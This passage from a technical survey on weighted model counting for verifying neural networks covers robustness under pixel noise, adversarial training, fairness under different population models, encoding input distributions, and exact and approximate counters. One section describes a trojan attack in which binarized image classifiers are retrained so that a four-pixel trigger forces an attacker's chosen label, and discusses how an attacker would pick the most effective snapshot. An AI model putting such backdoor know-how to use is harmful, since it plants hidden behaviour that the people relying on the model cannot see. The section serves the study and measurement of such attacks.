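The assumption about the original image also matters, because ARCH1 misclassifies 24% of test images. The noise leaves an image unchanged 36.6% of the time, so an image that the network already misclassifies has at least a 36.6% chance of getting a wrong label, however robust the network is to flips. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changes from the network's original label, whether or not that label is correct.

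### A ranking that depends on the noise

Which network is more robust can depend on how many pixels flip. ARCH4 has a slightly lower failure rate than ARCH1 at three flips (16.03% against 16.47%) but a much higher one at five (38.70% against 22.27%). Three is the most common number of flips when each pixel flips with probability 0.03, and five is when the probability is 0.05.

At the 1% noise level, the large difference at five flips has little effect on the probability of failure. ARCH4 has about 12.4 million more failing images at that distance than ARCH1, but each has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so together they add less than 0.05 percentage points. A single failing image with one flip adds nearly eight times as much as all 12.4 million. ARCH4 would be the more reliable network at this noise level if it had, on average, two fewer failing images than ARCH1 at distance 1, but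 we cannot tell from the published figures whether it does.

If the noise is higher and each pixel flips with probability 0.05, about 38% of noisy images have six or more flips, and NPAQ counted none of those. N₁ becomes even more important at lower noise levels, because with a flip probability of 0.001, 95% of the images that change at all have exactly one flip.

Another weakness of the comparison between ARCH1 and ARCH4 is that their rates at three flips differ by less than 3%, while NPAQ's guarantee allows each estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1.8. In practice NPAQ is much more accurate than that. Zhang and colleagues compared 294 of its estimates with exact counts, and all were within 20%. But even the averages over images were off by up to 5% for networks with 100-pixel inputs, so the ranking of the two networks at three flips could easily be wrong. The difference at five flips is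 far larger than any error Zhang and colleagues observed.

The other weakness affects the five-flip figure. NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of ARCH4's 30 images at that distance, so ARCH4's average presumably covers only 13 images, while ARCH1's covers all 30. If ARCH4 failed on fewer than 9.7% of the altered versions of the other 17 images, its average over all 30 would be lower than ARCH1's. The missing images may matter, because ARCH4's failure rate jumps by more than 17 percentage points between four flips and five, while the other networks' rates rise by four to eight. But the number of failures has little effect on NPAQ's running time, so there is no obvious reason for the unfinished images to have unusually few.

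### Did adversarial training help?

The same problem affects a comparison between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attack. In adversarial training, a developer generates altered images that fool the network and trains it on them with the correct labels. Baluta and colleagues tested two versions, each changing up to two pixels. One generated the altered images before retraining. The other generated them during retraining and replaced half of each batch with them. They took two snapshots of each of the four networks under each method, which gives 16 comparisons with the original networks.

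In 11 of the 16 cases, the retrained network had more failures within two flips than the original. ARCH1, for example, went from 561 failures to between 615 and 960. Baluta and colleagues take this to confirm an earlier suggestion that plain binarized networks can be more robust than hardened ones.

This is well supported for most of the 11 as a claim about the number of failing images, but it is less clear whether the retrained networks fail more often under noise. At the 1% level, an image with one flip is 99 times as likely as an image with two. A network with 98 more failures in total would therefore fail equally often if it had one fewer single-flip failure. The largest increase among the 11 is 460, for ARCH2, so a retrained network with five fewer single-flip failures per image than the original would fail less often within two flips in any of these comparisons. Adversarial training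 might well have this effect, since it includes images with a single flip, but the published counts cannot show whether it does.

### Triggers on static

Robustness counts cover images close to real ones. The counts for trojan attacks cover every possible image that contains the trigger, so they are far less representative of real inputs.

Baluta and colleagues adapted an existing attack to binarized networks. They chose neurons at random, used gradient descent to design a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrained the network to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. The trigger occupies four pixels and leaves 96 free. They attacked each of the four networks with five different target labels and saved a snapshot after 1, 10 and 30 rounds of training, which gives 60 networks. For each one, they used NPAQ to estimate the percentage of all 2⁹⁶ images with the trigger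 that get the attacker's label, and compared it with the same percentage for test images with the trigger.

For ARCH1 with target label 9, the final snapshot assigns the attacker's label to 0.19% of all images with the trigger, but to 77.70% of the real digits in the test set. The attack would seem to have almost completely failed if we judged it only by the uniform count.

Both figures can be right, because almost none of the 2⁹⁶ images looks like a digit. Under the uniform distribution, each of the 96 free pixels is independently black or white with equal probability, so a typical image looks like television static. Suppose we count an image as a digit if it lies within five pixel flips of any of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Even this generous definition covers at most 4.8 trillion images. After adding the trigger, these make up no more than about 6 in 10¹⁷ of the images that NPAQ counted.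 The 0.19% would therefore stay the same to at least a dozen decimal places whether the attack worked on all of them or none.

The count mostly measures how the network labels static. If a network divided static evenly among the ten digits, each label would get 10%. ARCH1 rarely labels static as 9 once the attack is complete, while one snapshot with target label 1 assigns that label to 70.31% of all images with the trigger. The trigger may be responsible, or this network may usually label static as 1 even without it. A second count, for images without the trigger, would help separate these explanations.

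The test images gave a higher success rate than the count in 51 of the 55 cases that NPAQ finished, but they can also give a lower one. For the final snapshot of ARCH4 with target label 5, the attack works on 25.39% of all images with the trigger and only 11.96% of test images.

The choice of measure also affects which network an attacker would use. For ARCH1 and target label 9, success on test images rises throughout training, from 53.67% to 61.85% to 77.70%, while the count rises from 2.29% to 12.11% and then falls to 0.19%. An attacker who relied on the count would choose the middle snapshot, which succeeds on test images almost 16 percentage points less often than the last one. The same snapshot scores highest on both measures in only ten of the 20 combinations of network and target label.

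Baluta and colleagues present the comparison as a test of whether an attack generalises beyond the images chosen to evaluate it. The count answers one version of that question, because it would be close to 100% if the trigger determined the label regardless of the rest of the image. A count of 0.19% proves that the attack depends heavily on the other pixels, but it does not estimate how often the attack would succeed in use.

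Their fairness results should be read with the same caution. On average, changing a person's recorded marital status, gender or race alters the predicted income for about 19% of all possible census records. This average gives a rare or absurd combination of age, education and occupation as much weight as a common one. For ARCH1, changing the recorded gender from female to male raises the predicted income for 9.13% of possible records and lowers it for 2.07%. Among real people, the difference could be larger, smaller or reversed.

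### When a uniform count is enough

If a uniform count finds no failures in a set of inputs, the probability of failure within that set is zero under every distribution. A distribution is still needed to work out how much of the probability the set contains. On a network with 784-pixel inputs, Zhang and colleagues found no failures within three pixel flips for eight of ten digit images. Under 1% noise, an image of that size has nearly eight flips on average, so this result covers only about 5% of noisy images. For a 100-pixel image, the same three-flip limit would cover 98% of them.

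A small count can also be enough, because the probability of failure is at most the number of failing inputs times the probability of the most likely one. In the 100-pixel example, no altered image has a probability above 0.37%. If only three images within two flips fail, the noise produces one of them at most 1.1% of the time. The bound is useless for ARCH1's 561 failures because it exceeds 100%.

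Exact counts can also reveal tampering, as they did for f and f₂, but two networks with equal counts may still behave differently.

In some applications the inputs are uniformly distributed, as when a network receives randomly generated keys, so the fraction of inputs that fail is the probability of failure the user needs.

For noisy images, a uniform count is most useful when it is split into a separate count for each distance. These counts are enough to compute the probability of failure at any noise level without running the counter again, provided the noise affects all pixels alike. In a digit that has been reduced to black and white, a pixel that was grey, on the edge of a stroke, may be much more likely to flip than one in an empty corner. Images at the same distance then have different probabilities, so the counts no longer determine the probability of failure, and each pixel needs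 its own literal weights.

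## Choosing an input distribution and writing it as weights

How often a network fails depends on its inputs as well as on the network. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that querying a function that outputs 0 or 1 does not reveal how often it outputs 1 if the distribution of its inputs is unknown. Anyone who wants a probability of failure must therefore supply an input distribution, and should first decide which event the probability is meant to describe.

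### Noise, populations and use

Suppose a bank uses a network to read handwritten digits on cheques, and wants to know how often the network would misread one particular 7 if a clerk scanned the cheque again. Only the scanning noise is random, so the result is the probability that noise changes the label of this image. The bank could estimate the noise by scanning the cheque a few hundred times and recording how often each pixel changes.

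The question might instead be how often the network misreads a 7 written by a randomly chosen customer. The distribution then describes a population in which each customer counts once. Fairness questions usually take this form because they compare groups of people. A census or a representative survey can supply the data.

To estimate what share of tomorrow's digits the network will misread, the bank needs the distribution of inputs expected in use. In this distribution, each cheque counts once, so a shop that pays in 200 cheques a week counts 200 times as much as a customer who pays in one. The bank can estimate the distribution from a log of past inputs, provided that tomorrow's cheques resemble the logged ones.

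A calculation may need more than one of these distributions. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani describe a camera that unlocks a gate for authorised people. They expect the developer to model the camera's sensor noise, and the verifier, who might be a regulator, to model the scenes in front of the camera. Multiplying the two distributions gives the joint distribution.

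*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) includes the input distribution in the requirement that a system must meet, alongside the property. It uses the uniform distribution when none is specified. This default is workable for a few well-understood features, but for images it measures failures almost entirely on random noise.

Good data may not exist. Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues note in *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* that the numbers in probabilistic models often come from experts who can give only rough estimates. In that case it makes sense to compute the answer for several plausible distributions, since using the wrong distribution can change the answer a great deal.

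### The same programs under different populations

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) applied the same fairness check to 13 small programs under three models of the population. The programs were five decision trees, five support vector machines (which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold) and three neural networks. Each classifies people as having a high or low income. A program passes if women are more than 85% as likely as men to be classified as having a high income.

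All three population models came from the same income dataset. The first treats a person's features as independent. The second is a Bayesian network, which allows them to be correlated. The third adds a constraint to that network that one feature cannot exceed another.

| Population model | Fair | Unfair | Not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
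| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Six of the 11 programs that were fair under independence were unfair under the Bayesian network. (The paper's text describes one of the six as unsettled, but its results table and totals count it as unfair.) With the constraint added, five of the six were still unfair, and the tool ran out of time on the other.

The decision trees had to pass the check under independence because none of them uses a person's sex. If sex is independent of every other feature, a program that ignores it must give women and men the same probability of a "high" classification. The Bayesian networks, however, allow sex to be correlated with features that the programs do use.

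All six changed verdicts concern decision trees or support vector machines. FairSquare settled only two of the three neural networks, which have one and two hidden neurons, and both were fair under every population model. The choice of distribution can therefore reverse a fairness verdict, but the experiment gives no example of this for a neural network. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) later reran the three networks with a faster verifier, which settled four more problems than FairSquare did within 15 minutes each.

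*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, built from census data for instance, and require every organisation to test its programs against it. The FairSquare results are a good argument for this, because a company that could choose its own population model could pass the test by assuming that the variables are independent and leaving sex out of the program.

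### Independent bits

Independence is still the right assumption for some inputs, and it is the easiest to write down. Each bit gets a pair of literal weights that add up to 1, as in the three-bit example. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) calls this special case of weighted model counting the circuit-output probability problem.

Only the ratio between the two weights affects the distribution, so weights of 3 and 1 describe the same bit as 0.75 and 0.25. Dudek and colleagues use this to write the distribution in log-linear form:

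P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ),  where θᵢ = ln( w(xᵢ) / w(¬xᵢ) ).

Changing xᵢ from 0 to 1 adds θᵢ to the exponent, which multiplies the probability by w(xᵢ)/w(¬xᵢ). A fair coin has θ = 0, and a bit that is 1 with probability 0.9 has θ = ln 9, or about 2.2. This form is convenient when the values of θ come from a statistical model, because w(xᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)) converts them to weights.

Many log-linear models also have terms for pairs of bits, such as x₁x₂. The formula above has none, so literal weights on the inputs alone cannot make one bit depend on another.

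Noise around an image b fits this scheme. If each pixel flips with probability p, then w(xᵢ) = 1 − p and w(¬xᵢ) = p when bᵢ = 1, and the two weights are swapped when bᵢ = 0. Each noisy image then has the same probability as in the calculation for ARCH1. A single weighted count of all failures within five flips would have made the missing number in that calculation unnecessary, because it weights each failing image by its probability and doesn't need a separate count for each distance.

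The flip probability can also differ from pixel to pixel. Suppose grey values run from 0 to 1, the software turns every value above 0.5 black, and the scanner adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A pixel on the edge of a stroke with a true value of 0.45 then flips with probability 0.31. A pixel in an empty corner, with a true value of 0, flips with probability of about 3 in 10 million. Each pixel gets its own pair of weights. Precise weights require more computation, however, and Bryant found that products of weights can become too small for standard floating-point numbers.

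This model suits sensor noise that affects each pixel separately. A crease or a smudge changes neighbouring pixels together, so modelling it requires a distribution in which bits can depend on each other.

### Correlated bits

Suppose x₁ is 1 with probability 0.5, and x₂ is 1 with probability 0.9 when x₁ is 1 and 0.2 when x₁ is 0. Overall, x₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The last column of the table gives the probabilities for two independent bits that are each 1 equally often.

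| x₁x₂ | Correlated bits | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 |
| 01 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 |
| 00 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 |
| The bits differ | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If a network fails exactly when the bits differ, treating them as independent more than triples its probability of failure.

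No choice of literal weights for x₁ and x₂ can produce the correlated column. Under any such weights, P(11) × P(00) equals P(10) × P(01), because both are the product of the same four literal weights. In the correlated column, these products are 0.18 and 0.005.

Sang, Beame and Kautz (2005) solve the problem in *Solving Bayesian Networks by Weighted Model Counting* by adding variables. A Bayesian network has a probability table for each variable, with one row for each combination of values of the variables it depends on. The paper gives each row a chance variable, which acts as a biased coin. In this example x₂ has two rows, so it needs two chance variables, c₁ and c₀, which are true with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. Since x₁ depends on no other variable, it serves as its own chance variable, with weights of 0.5 for true and 0.5 for false.

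Four clauses then make x₂ copy the appropriate coin:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬c₁ ∨ x₂),  (¬x₁ ∨ c₁ ∨ ¬x₂),

(x₁ ∨ ¬c₀ ∨ x₂),  (x₁ ∨ c₀ ∨ ¬x₂).

When x₁ is true, the clauses in the first line force x₂ to equal c₁ and those in the second line hold automatically. When x₁ is false, the second line forces x₂ to equal c₀. The coins already account for the randomness in x₂, so both of its literals get weight 1.

Adding the condition that x₁ and x₂ differ leaves four satisfying assignments:

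| x₁ | c₁ | c₀ | x₂ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 |

The total is 0.15, as it should be. Each input appears twice because one coin is always unused and may land either way. The two weights of the unused coin add up to 1, so the two entries for each input add up to its correct probability. For the input 10, this is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

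### Keeping the chance variables in the count

Projecting onto the input variables alone would give the wrong answer here, although it worked when the inputs were independent. Dudek and colleagues define a projected weighted count as a sum over assignments to the projection set, using only the weights of the variables in that set. If the set contains just x₁ and x₂, the count leaves out the weights of the coins. The inputs 10 and 01 then each get weight 0.5 × 1, so the computed probability that the bits differ is 1. Giving x₂ its overall weights of 0.55 and 0.45 doesn't fix this, because it treats the inputs as independent and gives 0.50.

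The projection set must therefore contain x₁, c₁ and c₀. It may also contain x₂, which the other three determine. Chakraborty and colleagues call a set of variables that determines all the others an independent support. The formula can be seen as a small circuit in front of the network that turns independent coin flips into correlated inputs. The counter should treat the coin flips as the inputs of the combined system.

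*On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) describes an alternative encoding with one variable for each table entry instead of one for each row. The variable for "x₂ is true, given that x₁ is true" has weight 0.9 when true and 1 when false, and the clauses make it true exactly when both x₁ and x₂ are true. Each input then has only one satisfying assignment, whose weight is the input's probability.

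Projecting these variables away is unsafe, even though the inputs determine them, because they carry all the weights. Without them, the counter would return the number of inputs on which the bits differ, which is 2. The weights 0.9 and 1 add up to 1.9, so a tool that rescales every pair to add up to 1 must multiply the result by the original sums afterwards.

### Categories and larger networks

Chance variables also deal with the unused codes described earlier, where three bits represent five categories and three of the eight patterns match no category. For a feature with k possible values, Sang and colleagues use k − 1 chance variables per row and try them in order. Each variable's weight is the probability of the corresponding feature value, given that all earlier variables are false. For five equally common categories, the weights are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The second category, for example,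 has probability 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5.

If the clauses then translate the chosen category into its three-bit code, the invalid patterns have zero probability, so there is no need to divide by the probability of a valid pattern.

A bit that depends on k other bits needs a table with 2ᵏ rows, so a practical input model allows each feature to depend on only a few others. In a 10-by-10 image, for example, each pixel could depend on the pixel above it and the one to its left. This takes 361 chance variables: four for each of the 81 pixels with two such neighbours, two for each of the 18 with one, and one for the corner. The model can represent how dark pixels tend to occur together, but most images it generates would still not look like digits.

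Sang and colleagues tested their counter on grids with this structure. Rows with a probability of 0 or 1 need no coin, which makes the formula easier to count. The counter handled grids of up to 324 variables when half of the variables had tables made up entirely of such rows, and up to 1,444 when 90% did. Those formulas contained no neural network, and adding one would make the problem harder.

### Regions with known probabilities

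A user may know only how often inputs fall into certain broad ranges. Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser (2013), in *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*, handle this with a usage profile. It divides the possible inputs into regions c₁, c₂, … that don't overlap, and assigns each region a probability pⱼ, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Inputs within a region are equally likely. If #(·) is the number of inputs that satisfy a condition and F describes a failure, then

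P(failure) = Σ pⱼ · #(F ∧ cⱼ) / #(cⱼ), summed over all the regions.

The method belongs to a line of work on ordinary software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) traces that work back to counting the inputs that follow each path through a program, with all inputs equally likely.

Filieri and colleagues use a simplified controller for an aircraft flap as an example. The flap has positions from 0 to 15. In one step, an actuator moves it 10 units or 1 unit towards its target position, and the wind pushes it by up to 15 units in either direction. The controller fails if the flap moves outside 0 to 15. Two usage profiles divide the wind into the same five ranges but give them different probabilities.

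| | Success in weak wind | Success in strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator that moves 10 units | 79.2% | 52.2% |
| Actuator that moves 1 unit | 60.2% | 51.9% |

The more powerful actuator succeeds 19 percentage points more often in weak wind, but the actuators succeed at nearly the same rate in strong wind. An engineer deciding whether to pay for the more powerful one would need to know how strong the wind is likely to be.

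Usage profiles don't require a weighted counter, because an unweighted counter can count the failures in each region separately. The earlier calculation for noisy digits works the same way, with one region for each number of flipped pixels.

Assuming a uniform distribution inside each region can still distort the result. In the three-bit example, x₁ was 1 with probability 0.9, x₂ with probability 0.1 and x₃ with probability 0.5. Suppose the user knows only the probability for x₁ and makes a profile with two regions, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0.

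| Network | Probability of failure, all three bits known | Probability of failure, profile on x₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| f₂ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| h | 0.405 | 0.225 |

The result for f₂ is exact, because x₂ does not affect whether it fails. The results for f and h are too low by almost half. Splitting each region by the value of x₂ would correct them, but the number of regions multiplies with each new feature. Ten features with five ranges each would require nearly 10 million regions.

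With approximate counting, the weighted sum also becomes less certain as the number of regions grows. If every count is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, so is the weighted sum, but each count can miss this range with probability up to δ. With five regions and δ = 0.2 for each, these probabilities add up to 1, which gives no useful bound on the chance that at least one count misses. Setting δ to 0.04 for each region keeps that chance at or below 0.2.

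### Mixtures and learned models

Suppose the bank sends 70% of its cheques through a new scanner that flips 1% of pixels, and the rest through an old one that flips 5%. This is a mixture, a distribution that first picks one of several component distributions at random and then draws an input from it. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = 0.7 · W₁(F) + 0.3 · W₂(F),

where W₁ and W₂ are weighted counts with the weights for each scanner. Two runs of the counter are enough. Alternatively, one more chance variable can choose the scanner within a single formula.

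Pixels flip independently on each scanner but not in the mixture. If many pixels have flipped, the cheque probably went through the old scanner, so other pixels are more likely to have flipped too. Mixtures can therefore express correlations. For example, the correlated bits above are an equal mixture of two simple distributions. In the first, x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is 1 with probability 0.9. In the second, x₁ is always 0 and x₂ is 1 with probability 0.2.

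Nobody can write a realistic distribution over handwritten digits or census records by hand, but a program can learn one from examples. Morettin and colleagues show how to encode two kinds of learned model. One is a density estimation tree, which sorts inputs into leaves through a series of yes/no tests and stores the total probability of the inputs that reach each leaf. It works as a usage profile whose regions are learned from the data. For binary inputs, each leaf fixes the bits tested along its path and treats the remaining bits as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

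A sum-product network builds a distribution from distributions over single features, using products and weighted sums. A product combines distributions over separate sets of features and treats them as independent, while a weighted sum mixes distributions over the same features. Layers of products and sums can represent complicated dependencies. For binary features, the chance variables already described are enough to encode the whole network. Some select a component at each sum, and others set the values of individual features.

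Some learned models have no such structure and can only compute the probability of a given input. Chakraborty and colleagues designed a counter that can handle such models because it treats the weight function as a black box. It works well only if the tilt, the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight of a satisfying assignment, is small. They argue that a small tilt is realistic in many applications, but it is doubtful for noise. If each pixel flips independently with probability 0.01, a failing image with one flip is about 96 million times as likely as one with five.

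The learned distributions in published tests have been small. Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from income data that models the population with Bayesian networks and includes neural networks of up to 10,000 neurons. Their verifier solved seven of the eight main problems within an hour each, but these problems describe each person by at most eight features. The verifier accepts any distribution for which it can calculate the probability that all features lie within given ranges, including mixtures and Bayesian networks.

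### Conditioning on nearby images

A robustness property concerns only inputs close to a given image. Its probability is therefore conditional:

P(misclassified | near) = W(near ∧ misclassified) / W(near).

Sang and colleagues give the same rule for any question about a Bayesian network. The clauses that define the distribution go into the formulas for both the numerator and the denominator, while the neural network is needed only in the numerator.

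The weights determine what the ratio measures, even though the formulas for "near" and "misclassified" stay the same. If every literal has weight 1/2, the ratio is the fraction of nearby images that are misclassified, as in NPAQ's results. If the weights describe noise, it is the probability of an error given that the noise flipped only a few pixels. If they describe the inputs expected in use, it is the probability of an error on real inputs that resemble this image.

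Conditioning on one independent bit only requires changing that bit's weights. To condition on x₃ = 1 in the three-bit example, the user sets w(x₃) = 1 and w(¬x₃) = 0. The denominator becomes 1, so the weighted count for f is 0.09, the conditional probability from the opening example. This shortcut fails if the bit depends on others. For the correlated bits, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the probability of x₁ = 1 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so the user must still divide by 0.55.

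### Computing the denominator exactly

The denominator W(near) is usually much easier to compute than the numerator because it does not involve the neural network. If "near" means at most k flips and every pixel flips with the same probability p, W(near) is a sum of binomial probabilities. For 100 pixels, p = 0.01 and k = 2, the sum is 0.921.

If the flip probabilities differ, the user can process the pixels one at a time. Let q_d be the probability of exactly d flips so far. A new pixel that flips with probability pᵢ changes it to

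new q_d = (1 − pᵢ) · q_d + pᵢ · q_(d−1),

since either the new pixel stays the same after d earlier flips, or it flips after d − 1. Take three pixels with flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. After one pixel, q₀ = 0.9 and q₁ = 0.1. After two, they are 0.72 and 0.26, and after three, 0.504 and 0.398. The probability of at most one flip is therefore 0.902. For a 100-pixel image and up to five flips, this takes only a few hundred steps.

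If the input distribution is a Bayesian network, an exact weighted counter can compute W(near) using only the clauses for the distribution and the distance limit. This formula is far smaller than one that includes a neural network, but a dense Bayesian network can still make it hard to count.

Conditioning a mixture can change the proportions of its components, so averaging the conditional rates with the original weights can give the wrong combined rate. In the bank's mixture, the new scanner flips at most two pixels 92.1% of the time and the old one only 11.8% of the time. Among cheques with at most two flips, the old scanner's share therefore falls from 30% to about 5%. Suppose the network misreads 5% of these cheques from the new scanner and 12% from the old. The correct combined rate is about 5.4%, but averaging the two rates with weights of 70% and 30% gives 7.1%. The correct rate comes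 from dividing the weighted sum of the two numerators by the weighted sum of the two denominators, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in both sums.

### How the errors combine

If the denominator is exact, the ratio has the same guarantee as the numerator. If both are estimates within a factor of 1 + ε, the numerator may be too high while the denominator is too low, so the ratio can be wrong by a factor of (1 + ε)². The probability that at least one estimate misses its range is at most 2δ.

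For NPAQ's default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, and a true probability of failure of 5%, the difference is large:

| Denominator | Guaranteed range for the estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.8% to 9.0% | at least 80% |
| Estimated | 1.5% to 16.2% | at least 60% |

The relative guarantee helps because dividing the numerator by the denominator does not change its relative error. An absolute error bound of 0.01 would be useless if the denominator were 0.001.

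Fairness comparisons need more accurate counts because they divide one conditional probability by another, which involves four weighted counts. The two denominators, the probabilities of being female and male, depend only on the distribution, so they can often be computed exactly. Even if a program treats women and men identically, errors in the other two counts can make the estimated ratio too low by a factor of (1 + ε)², and the user must also allow for it being too high by the same factor. To be sure of showing that such a program's ratio is above 0.85, the user needs (1 + ε)⁴ to be less than 1/0.85, so ε can be no larger than about 0.04, a twentieth of NPAQ's default.

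Boetius and colleagues instead use lower and upper bounds that are certain to hold. If the numerator lies between 0.010 and 0.012 and the denominator between 0.20 and 0.25, the ratio lies between 0.010/0.25 = 4% and 0.012/0.20 = 6%. Their verifier keeps tightening the bounds until they are tight enough to answer the question. They also advise first checking that the lower bound on the denominator is above zero, because the ratio is undefined if the condition has zero probability.

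## Computing the weighted count

Given the formula and its weights, a counter has to add up the weights of the failing inputs without listing them one by one. Exact counters rewrite the formula so that a single pass of multiplication and addition gives the answer. Approximate counters pick a random fraction of the solutions, count those, and scale up the result. Unequal weights add almost no work for exact counters but make approximate counting much harder. This is a problem because approximate counters have been more successful than exact ones on neural networks.

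### Multiplying at "and", adding at "or"

The network f outputs 1 when x₃ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂) is true. With the earlier weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of this is 0.455. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5, which is too high because it counts the inputs with x₁ = x₂ = 1 twice.

Rewriting x₁ ∨ x₂ as x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) removes the overlap. The result is now 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.455. Subtracting it from 0.5, the probability that x₃ = 1, gives 0.045, the probability that f fails.

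The rewritten formula is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. Bryant defines this form by three conditions:

- negation applies only to single variables;
- the two sides of every "and" have no variables in common, so their weights can be multiplied;
- no assignment satisfies both sides of an "or", so their weights can be added.

The calculation also relies on the weights of each variable's two literals adding up to 1. The left side of x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) does not contain x₂, so it covers both values of x₂, whose weights add up to 1. If every literal had weight 1, the same pass would give 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, although x₁ ∨ x₂ has three satisfying assignments. The rescaling described earlier corrects this. Weights of 1/2 give 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and multiplying by 2 × 2 gives 3.

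The number of operations needed to compute a weighted count is proportional to the size of the d-DNNF formula. The formula does not depend on the weights, so trying another distribution requires only another pass over it. Bryant used the compiler D4 to convert 100 competition formulas to d-DNNF, which took an average of 138 seconds each. Computing a weighted count on a converted formula then took about two seconds. A user who managed to compile a robustness formula could vary the noise on every pixel with little extra computation.

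A formula for "the network does not output 7" with no limit on distance would be even more useful. It would work for noise around any image of a 7, because moving the noise to another image only changes the weights. However, it would have to describe the network's behaviour on all possible images, which would probably make it much harder to compile.

### Splitting the formula

*gDMC* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how most exact counters work. The counter picks a variable, counts the solutions with it true and with it false, and adds the two results. Each choice simplifies the clauses, and a clause with only one literal left forces that literal to be true. If the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variables in common, the counter solves each group separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the result for each group in case the same group appears again.

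Recording these steps produces a d-DNNF formula, with an "or" for every choice and an "and" for every split. Fichte and Hecher's example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d), splits immediately into its two clauses. The variables a, b, c and d are true with probabilities 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, so the first clause has weight 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825 and the second has weight 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Their product is 0.759, which equals the sum of the weights of all nine satisfying assignments.

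Neural networks probably offer few such splits, because every neuron in an ordinary layer depends on every output of the previous layer. This may be why exact counters have solved far fewer of NPAQ's robustness formulas than approximate counters.

In projected counting, splitting on an auxiliary variable can count the same input twice, because the input may appear in both branches and the counter adds their results. Counters usually avoid this by splitting on input variables first. When only auxiliary variables remain, the counter checks whether they have any solution, and uses 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. But the counter then can't always choose the variable that would split the formula best.

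### When the numbers are too small

Computers usually store fractions as double-precision numbers, or doubles, which range from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸. Bryant gave each of the 100 compiled formulas ten random sets of nonnegative weights and computed the results in doubles. Of these 1,000 evaluations, 628 failed, 419 by overflowing to infinity and 209 by underflowing to zero. With the formulas' original weights, 45 of the 100 failed, mostly by underflow.

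Overflow is not a concern when each pair of weights adds up to 1, because every intermediate result is then a probability. Underflow matters only when the final answer is itself tiny, since otherwise the lost terms are too small to affect it. For example, if each pixel of a 784-pixel image is 1 with probability 2/3, the probability of a single image can be as low as 3⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁷⁴. Computing how often the network fails near such an image means dividing one tiny probability by another, and both may underflow, leaving 0/0.

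Bryant solves this by storing a separate 64-bit exponent with each double. All 1,000 evaluations then succeeded and took only 7% longer. Exact fractions would also work, but took about 90 times as long and ran out of memory in 50 cases.

Rounding is much less of a problem than one might expect after a billion operations. A double is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶, so call a relative error of 2⁻⁵³ one unit. When all weights are nonnegative:

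- a literal weight starts with an error of at most one unit;
- multiplying two numbers adds their errors, plus at most two units;
- adding two numbers gives at most the larger of their errors, plus one unit.

Errors accumulate mainly through multiplication, but the two sides of an "and" share no variables, so the total error grows at most linearly with the number of variables. For the type of d-DNNF that most counters produce, Bryant proves that the error is at most 4n − 2 units for n variables. For NPAQ's largest formulas, with about 3.5 million variables, this bound is less than two parts in a billion.

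This guarantee does not hold for negative weights, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers can cancel almost all the accurate digits. Probabilities are never negative, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic is reliable for them as long as the numbers stay in range.

### Halving the solutions at random

An approximate counter can avoid compiling the formula by adding random XOR constraints. Each constraint takes a random subset of the input variables and fixes whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Li, Jiang and Xue (2026), in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization*, explain that each constraint removes roughly half of the solutions. After m constraints, about N/2ᵐ of the original N remain. Once few enough remain, the counter uses a SAT solver to find them one at a time and multiplies their number by 2ᵐ.

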